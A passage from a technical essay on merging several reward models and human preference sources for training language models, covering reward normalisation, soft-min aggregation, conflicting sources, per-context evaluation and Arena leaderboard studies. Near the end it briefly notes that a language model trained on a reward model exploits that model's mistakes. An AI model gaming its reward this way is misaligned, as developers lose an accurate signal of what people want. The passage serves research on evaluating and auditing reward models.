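A test of the harmlessness model's accuracy wouldn't detect a change in the scale of its scores. In theory, all Bradley–Terry models score responses in the same unit, but careless annotators shrink the gaps between scores and overfitting can inflate them. The developer can check each model's scale by comparing its predicted preference rates with the observed rates on held-out judgements.

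Developers often normalise each model's scores before adding them together, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. According to *Decomposer* (2026), a study of converting music into computer programs, the rewards that vary most can otherwise dominate the total, even when the developer has given other rewards substantial weight.

When developers use several rewards in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, it matters whether they add the rewards before or after normalising them. GRPO has the language model write several answers to each prompt and normalises their rewards within that group. Developers usually add the rewards first and normalise the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this can lose information, using an example with two answers and two rewards based on pass-or-fail tests. If one answer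 fails both tests, the other gets the same training signal of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. Normalising each reward before adding gives 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two.

In experiments, normalising the rewards first raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more answers within the length limit. These rewards measured correctness and length, not human preferences, so the gain may not be the same size for merged reward models.

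*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalising them gives the same signal to any two reward combinations with the same total, if the other answers in the group stay the same. This is a defect only if the developer cares about more than the total. Normalising each reward before adding doesn't always distinguish such combinations either. For example, if two of three answers pass only the first test and the third passes only the second, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, although Liu, Dong and colleagues present this as a case where their method preserves the difference.

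Normalising within each prompt can also exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose two recipes score 3 and 1 for helpfulness, and 5.00 and 5.01 for harmlessness. After normalising, the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness are equal and opposite, so the recipes tie. Dividing by a standard deviation calculated across many prompts avoids this, because a difference of 0.01 stays small.

Normalising doesn't correct for overlap between models either. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards raise each other's covariance with the total. If two of three normalised rewards are identical and the third is uncorrelated with them, the total's covariance with each of the identical rewards is twice its covariance with the third. Adding a second reward model that also favours long answers therefore gives length more influence, even if every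 model has the same weight.

Weights may also fail to produce the intended priorities when one reward is much easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a language model could keep optimizing for the easier reward even when the harder one had more weight. To address this, they count the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

### Requiring every score to be good enough

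A weighted average lets an excellent score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. To limit this, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before adding. For each criterion, the developer chooses a reference response that is just good enough, and replaces the reward r with

ln σ(r − r_reference).

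This is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good enough on every criterion. This assumes that, for a given response, the judgements on different criteria are independent.

Suppose one response beats both the helpfulness reference and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time, while another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the harmlessness reference 99% of the time. Adding the raw rewards gives both responses 4.39. After the transformation, the combined reward corresponds to an 81% chance of being good enough on both criteria for the first response and a 45% chance for the second. The transformation is nearly flat for high rewards, so raising an already high score adds little to the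 combined reward.

The reference also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. For harmlessness, the reference can be the reward for a canned refusal, and for helpfulness, it can be a high percentile of the rewards for the language model's own answers. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, the transformed reward performed worse than the untransformed one.

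"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" used the two halves of HH-RLHF to train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then used those models to fine-tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Summing the transformed scores produced more answers that beat the original model's median on both criteria than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores did. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes.

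The strictest rule scores a response by the *minimum* of its rewards. With the original scores in the earlier table, B wins because its lowest score is 0.8 and A's is 0. Adding 2 to both harmlessness scores doesn't change the preferences either model predicts, but it raises A's minimum to 2 and B's to 1, so A wins.

| Merging rule | Adding a constant to one model's scores on a prompt | Doubling one model's scores |
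|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect on the ranking | Can change the winner |
| Sum after the transformation | No effect, if the reference shifts too | Can change the winner |
| Minimum | Can change the winner | Can change the winner |

A formula with one adjustable parameter, α, covers the range between the average and the minimum:

merged reward = (1/α) × ln(average of e^(α × reward)).

The result approaches the average as α approaches zero and the minimum as α becomes very negative. For rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.50, the minimum is 0.20, and α = −5 gives 0.33.

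*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adapts this formula to groups with private data. Its version behaves roughly like a weighted average that gives more weight to groups the language model has served badly so far. If two groups' past rewards average 0.6 and 0.7, their weights are 73% and 27%. In tests on survey questions, this improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with plain averaging. In most tests, it also gave better overall results than taking the minimum.

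These tests largely avoided the unit problem because every reward used the same scale, from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the language model's answer matched a group's predicted survey responses. Reward models trained on comparisons don't have a common scale.

### Combining evidence instead of scores

Another approach treats each source as evidence about a single underlying reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two responses, and switching off a robot is a choice between stopping and letting it continue. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward r, their likelihoods multiply:

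P(all feedback given r) = P(first piece given r) × P(second piece given r) × …

Each source can have its own coefficient for how consistently it picks high-reward options. When all the feedback is comparisons, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of training losses, so the method is the same as pooling the data with a separate scale for each source.

The same approach can combine finished reward functions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) infers a common reward from rewards that people designed separately for several robot environments. It treats each reward as evidence only about which behaviour is good in its own environment. Across two user studies, designing the rewards separately took people 51% less time on average than designing one reward for all the environments, and the results lost 70% less reward in new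 environments. A reward model trained on one context may likewise deserve only limited trust on responses from another.

Which type of feedback is more informative depends on how one measures it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can rule out more possible rewards than demonstrations or corrections, because a comparison can involve any two behaviours, even ones with different starting points. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that a single demonstration was more informative than a single comparison when people chose consistently, and less informative when they made many mistakes.

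Multiplying likelihoods is the correct way to combine independent evidence if the model of how each source behaves is right. If any of these models is wrong, the combined estimate can be wrong despite having a small margin of error. Suppose 18 of 20 people in one source prefer A to B, and 2 of 20 do in another. Separately, the sources give reward gaps between A and B of 2.2 and −2.2, each with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5. Multiplying their likelihoods gives a gap of 0 with a margin of 0.6, which is a narrower range than either source's and overlaps with neither.

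Overestimating how consistently people choose also causes false confidence. Suppose A is truly better by a gap of 2 and someone mistakenly picks B. With a coefficient of 1, this mistake has a 12% probability under the true reward. With a coefficient of 3, the probability is 0.2%, so one mistake counts as strong evidence against the true reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* therefore recommends a low coefficient when a good estimate isn't available. A developer can estimate the coefficient by asking people to give feedback according to a known reward and measuring how often they make mistakes.

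### Staying uncertain when sources conflict

Lowering a source's coefficient doesn't help if the source is wrong in a consistent direction. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. She may have said so to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and failing. The paper's method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a range of plausible rewards instead of deciding which source is right, so that an AI agent can ask for more information before doing something irreversible.

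They propose four requirements for this range, assuming that each reward is a weighted sum of features:

- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If one source cares mostly about a flight's price and the other mostly about its length, the range should include rewards that favour a flight in between.
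- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the range should lead to it too.
- The behaviours favoured by the two sources should be about equally common, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

MIRD chooses a random mixing proportion, simulates agents that follow each source, mixes their behaviour in that proportion, and infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this produces the range of rewards. Because MIRD mixes behaviour instead of scores, the scale of each source's scores matters much less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward in the range achieves at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two sources.

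MIRD meets the last two requirements but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose rewards mix the two sources' feature weights. It meets the first, second and fourth requirements, but only a weak form of the third.

A toy cooking experiment shows the difference. An agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo any step. One source gives cake a reward of 3, the other gives toast a reward of 3, and both give pasta a reward of 1. The planner tries to keep open any option that might be best under a reward in the range. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it kept the flour, in case each source had overvalued the food it rated highest. When the two rewards were simply added, it made cake or toast immediately.

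In another test, one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the rewards always led the agent to make toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the agent was least likely to favor toast just because its reward was larger, though it sometimes did nothing instead of making dough.

The experiment used a small grid world with known rules and two linear rewards. Each sample from the range requires inferring a reward from simulated behaviour, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take too much computation in realistic settings. They also didn't test whether an agent could use the range to choose good questions. If both sources favour the same harmful behaviour, the third requirement makes MIRD more confident in it.

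## Evaluating a reward model trained on combined feedback

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. When the test pairs come from several contexts, overall accuracy weights each context by the number of pairs it supplied. With 800 pairs from one context and 200 from another, for example, accuracy on the first context counts four times as much as accuracy on the second.

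| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| First context (800 pairs) | 80% | 74% |
| Second context (200 pairs) | 50% | 70% |
| All 1,000 pairs | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Average of the two contexts | 65% | 72% |

P gets 740 pairs right and Q gets 732, but if the two contexts count equally, Q leads by 7 percentage points. P leads only when the first context makes up more than 77% of the total, and it happened to make up 80% of this test set.

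Each model is better in one context, so this isn't Simpson's paradox. Both models are scored on the same test pairs, so a model that was better in both contexts would be better overall under any weights. Here, the choice depends on how much each context matters. Sampling error could easily explain the 0.8-point difference overall, but not the 20-point difference in the second context. Collecting more pairs in the same proportions might confirm P's overall lead, but it wouldn't make P the better choice for people in the second context.

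### Benchmarks that report results by domain

A reward model's average score on a public benchmark depends on the mix of prompts and can hide failures on one kind of prompt. RM-Bench, for example, tests whether a reward model detects small errors in content and ignores differences in style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), 529 of its 1,327 prompts are about mathematics and 129 are general chat, so an average over prompts gives mathematics about four times the influence of chat. The right answer is a refusal for 284 of the safety prompts and a helpful reply for the other 157, which are harmless but sound alarming (such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game). A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 64% on safety while getting all the harmless prompts wrong.

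RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six subsets, and most cases contain one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as a judge on five of the subsets. It averaged 55.8%, but its scores ranged from 74.8% on staying focused on the question to 26.7% on following precise instructions, which is barely better than guessing.

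Results for the same domain can also differ between benchmarks. The reward model in *RM-OPD* (2026) averages 79.5% over twelve subsets from six benchmarks, but its accuracy on code is 95.0% in RewardBench and 60.6% in RM-Bench. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports a similar range for one Bradley–Terry reward model, from 61.7% to 93.9% across five benchmarks. A label such as "code" is therefore not enough to predict a reward model's accuracy in a given context.

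*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models separately on six dimensions of preference instead of on different topics, and finds that they often struggle to capture several dimensions at once. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures accuracy again after changing the prompts or the style of the responses. On RM-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, a small InternLM2 reward model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy after one change to the prompts, while a recent Skywork model lost none under any of ten changes.

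Few of these tests measure disagreement between people. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can identify which response suits a particular person. The best model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Larger models weren't reliably better, since a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in every domain.

Accuracy also depends on how many of the test pairs people disagree about. In *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), three people compared each pair of AI-generated data dashboards. An AI judge agreed with them on 92.3% of the pairs where they were unanimous, but on only 66.0% of the rest. The same judge would score 87% on a test set with 80% unanimous pairs and 71% on one with 20%. A lower score in one context may therefore mean only that people there disagree more.

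### Pooled votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards are the best-documented case of pooled preferences. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. The site publishes some of the votes, with the language and type of each prompt, so researchers can check how well the pooled ranking describes different groups.

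*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, May 2026) analyses about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. It concludes that the global ranking hides coherent groups with conflicting preferences, and that language explains much of the conflict. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings fitted to single language families. Grok-4, third overall, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

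The paper gives two different figures for how many votes cancel each other out and does not explain the difference. The figure is nearly two-thirds of decisive votes in the abstract and 72.28% in the introduction. The paper defines cancelling only for the second figure, where two votes cancel if they compare the same two models and favour opposite ones. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, for example, 80 of the 100 votes cancel. A figure of 72.28% therefore means that the more popular model in each pair won about 64% of the votes on average, while two-thirds would mean 67%.

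Neither figure shows that groups of voters disagree. The same number of votes would cancel even if every voter had an identical 64% chance of choosing the more popular model. Arena also tends to match models of similar strength, which makes close results more common. If every vote were a coin flip and the votes were spread evenly over the 1,326 possible pairs, about 90% would cancel.

The main evidence that the groups are coherent is that scores were about a hundred times more spread out in rankings for single languages and language families than in the global ranking. But Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, and such small groups can produce a huge spread even if everyone votes at random. Linking 52 models takes at least 51 comparisons, so 50 votes can't link them all. If nobody compares the same pair twice and no chain of comparisons returns to its starting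 point, some set of scores predicts every vote perfectly. Fitting then pushes the scores as far apart as the software allows.

The paper also tests each ranking on the same votes that produced it, which favours small groups. It includes random groups for comparison, and their scores were much less spread out, but it doesn't say how large those groups were. A better test would fit each ranking to some of a group's votes, use it to predict the rest, and compare the results with those for random groups of the same size. Until someone does this, it isn't clear how much of the spread, or of Grok-4's fall, comes from small samples.

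In the paper, five rankings together cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability, such as 65%. At that threshold, one method picked the rankings for Thai, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian specialist knowledge. However, a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, even one for a different language. Five random rankings with widely separated scores would cover about 97% of votes, because each has an even chance of favouring the winner and all five would fail on only one vote in 32. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters fall into five groups.

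The paper's claim that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable is also too strong. It rests on a 50-point gap on Arena's website, which the paper converts to a 53% chance of winning. On the usual Elo scale, 50 points means a 57% chance. In the paper's own global ranking, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, which gives the first at least a 66% chance of winning.

Comparing rankings by topic gives firmer evidence that pooling hides real differences. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes into 53 mid-level topics and adjusted the win rates for small samples. The rankings for some topics correlated with the overall ranking at above 0.93, but the correlation was 0.70 for web design code and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.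 MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, so the overall ranking largely reflects what developers ask about.

The meaning of a vote also varies. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, users chose the correct one 74% of the time. When the prompt was just a greeting, they picked a winner 79% of the time, although the answers were often nearly identical. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose topics, weight them and see the resulting ranking.

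### A ranking for any mix of prompts

Sorting votes by topic works only for common topics. SQL database queries make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable ranking for them would take 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, avoid this by training a language model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley–Terry score for every model on that prompt. They replaced the network's usual output layer with one that gives a score for each of 130 models, and trained it on up to 1.5 million votes. To rank models for a particular mix of prompts, such as a company's past queries, they combine the predictions in three steps:

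1. For each prompt, convert the difference between two models' scores into a predicted win rate.
2. Average the win rates over the mix of prompts.
3. Fit one new Bradley–Terry model to these averages.

If the predictions are right, the refit gives the same scores as collecting unlimited votes on that mix of prompts. The scores also depend on how much weight each pair of models gets in the refit. If every pair is weighted equally, the refit ranks the models by average win rate, as in the earlier proof about round-robins.

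Averaging the scores directly would be simpler than refitting, but it can give a different ranking, as it can with separate reward models. Suppose 80% of a company's prompts are emails, where model A beats model B 65% of the time, and 20% are SQL queries, where B wins 98% of the time. A scores 0.62 higher than B on emails and 3.89 lower on SQL, so the weighted average puts B ahead by 0.28. But A wins 52.4% of the time overall, and refitting to that rate puts A ahead by 0.10. Frick and colleagues prefer refitting because a higher average score doesn't necessarily mean a model wins more often.

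In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, the combined rankings came close to those from real votes after only 100 to 250 prompts. In January 2025, a system that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score reached first place on Arena, 25 points above the best single model. The method adjusts for the mix of prompts but not the mix of people, so a company whose staff have different tastes from Arena's voters would still get a ranking based on the voters' preferences.

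### Leaderboards with more than one winner

The share of people who prefer each model in every pair isn't enough to tell whether a ranking serves everyone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models and two possible populations. In one, 60% of people rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the other, people's rankings are more varied, and each person's favourite is A, B or C. The preference rates for every pair are the same in both populations, so both get the same Bradley–Terry ranking, with A, B and C at the top. Those three suit the varied population well, but they are the models that 40% of the divided population like least.

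Haghtalab and colleagues propose a requirement called local stability. A ranking's top k models are stable if no other model is preferred to all k of them by more than 1/k of people. In the divided population, 40% of people, more than a third, prefer F to each of A, B and C, so the top three is unstable. In a simulation based on Arena votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed this test for the top four and the top five when people within each topic had similar tastes. Their rankings passed for every k, but their method needs several comparisons from each person, chosen as the voting proceeds, and can't use an existing set of anonymous votes.

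Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, split Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. When they pooled the votes, the maximal lottery assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse for some languages than for others. They then chose probabilities to maximise the win rate in the worst-served group, which spread the probability over four models.

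One of their invented examples shows that a small change in who votes can substantially change the pooled lottery's result, even when nobody's preferences change. English users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish users' preferences form a cycle with majorities of the same size: they prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The lottery always picks model 1 if English users cast 51% of the votes, but if they cast 49%, it picks model 1 and model 3 about half the time each.

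### Changing a few votes

A leaderboard's order can also depend on very few votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, estimated how much each vote affects the scores, altered the most influential ones and refitted the ranking. Reversing 3 or deleting 5 of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top model. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking, so this sensitivity to a few votes is a sign of near-ties and a risk of manipulation, not general unreliability. When the researchers counted a change in order only if the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped, changing the order took about 13 times as many altered votes on average.

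Withdrawing a model can have a larger effect. Removing one model and its 6.2% of the votes changed the rank of 28 others, one of them by ten places. A leaderboard's order can therefore change when a company retires an old model, just as removing green changed the winner in the earlier colour example.

### What carries over to reward models

A reward model scores responses to a particular prompt, so it can score one AI system's answers higher on mathematics prompts and another's higher on history prompts. A single leaderboard score for each system can't show this difference. The reward model can also account for language, which is visible in the prompt. Differences between topics and languages on Arena therefore don't prove that one reward function would fit the votes badly. The harder problem for a reward model is disagreement between people who ask the same question, which can't be measured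 well from the Arena data because they don't identify voters.

Retraining a reward model without a particular annotator or source is a more useful check than dropping individual votes and refitting the scores, because most responses in reward-model data appear in only one comparison.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that people choose more decisively between closely related models than Bradley–Terry scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. Reward models could make similar errors because they often learn from two answers by the same language model. Nobody has confirmed this, and Bakshi and colleagues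 offer it only as a hypothesis because Arena scores describe models, not individual answers.

The dependence on weights does carry over, and refitting still works as a remedy. If a reward model takes the context as an input and accurately predicts preference rates within each context, a developer can average those rates with chosen weights and fit a single reward to the averages.

A language model trained on a reward model's scores changes its answers to raise those scores, including in ways that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs of responses and still be exploited this way. Leaderboard rankings don't have this problem because they compare systems that already exist.

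### An audit of a pooled reward model

Before looking at results, the developer should write down which contexts the reward model will serve, how much weight each gets, and how large a drop in performance is acceptable in any of them. Otherwise, the developer can easily choose weights that favour the model they already prefer. For every context, the test data should include prompts and annotators that were not used in training.

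If people in a context split 70 to 30 on every pair, no reward model can predict more than 70% of individual judgements. The developer should therefore compare the pooled model's accuracy in each context with that of a model trained only on that context. In the opening example, P's 50% accuracy in the second context is a warning because Q's 70% shows that a better result was possible.

A reward model is calibrated if, when it predicts a 70% preference rate, people prefer that response about 70% of the time. Checking calibration can reveal problems that accuracy misses. In the earlier medical example, the pooled model predicted a rate of 70%, which was exactly right for the combined data but wrong for both groups of judges. The model still had the highest possible accuracy in each group, 90% and 50%, so only a calibration check within each group would reveal the error.

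Good calibration is harder on open-ended questions. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions were off by an average of 16 percentage points for prompts with one correct answer and 26 points for prompts with several. The sample was small and the reward model is now old, but the method is easy to repeat. The results on related models are a reason to also check calibration separately for pairs written by the same language model and pairs written by different ones.

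To check for reversals, the developer trains a separate reward model on each context, scores the same responses with these models and the pooled model, and looks for pairs that every separate model ranks one way and the pooled model ranks the other. Some reversals will occur by chance, so the developer should also retrain the pooled model with a different random seed and count how often it ranks a pair differently. The separate models may be wrong about responses unlike their training data, so people from each context should judge a sample of the reversed pairs.

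To test how much the pooled model depends on the mixing ratio, the developer retrains it with each context's share of the data halved and then doubled, keeping the total amount of training the same. Small changes in the scores are unavoidable, so the developer checks whether the highest-scoring responses change, and whether they change more than they do with a new random seed.

Training a reward model on all but one context and testing it on the one left out gives an idea of how it would treat a new group of users. Accuracy well below 50% means that the missing context conflicts with the others, as when Anthropic's model trained on helpfulness was tested on harmlessness comparisons. Training another model with the same amount of data removed at random shows how much of any drop in accuracy comes from having less data.

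The most expensive and most informative test is to collect new human judgements of the responses that the pooled model scores highest. The model picks the best of, say, 16 new responses to each prompt, and people from each context compare its choice with the current system's answer. This is informative because picking the highest-scoring response favours responses that the model overrates. About 200 judgements per context are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50% about 80% of the time. People should follow their own context's instructions and use its usual feedback format, since Bansal and colleagues found that the format can change which reward model looks better.

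This last test should decide whether to deploy the model. If people in any context clearly prefer the current system's answers, the developer shouldn't deploy the pooled model for that context, however high its overall accuracy. For example, if the new answers win 42% of 200 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 49%, entirely below 50%. Even if the two systems are equally good, with 20 contexts there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will fail this test by luck, so the developer should repeat the test in any context that fails. Where a bad answer could seriously hurt someone, the developer should deploy the model only if the results rule out a meaningful loss.

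A confirmed reversal should also stop deployment if it affects a whole kind of response rather than an isolated pair. If people in every context prefer short, accurate answers and the pooled model ranks long, inaccurate ones higher, no choice of weights can justify its ranking. Sensitivity to the mixing ratio is different because the contexts may really disagree. If they do, the developer has to choose the weights deliberately or give the model the context as an input. Poor results on a held-out context are a reason to limit the model to the contexts it was trained on, provided the system can recognise when a conversation comes from another context.
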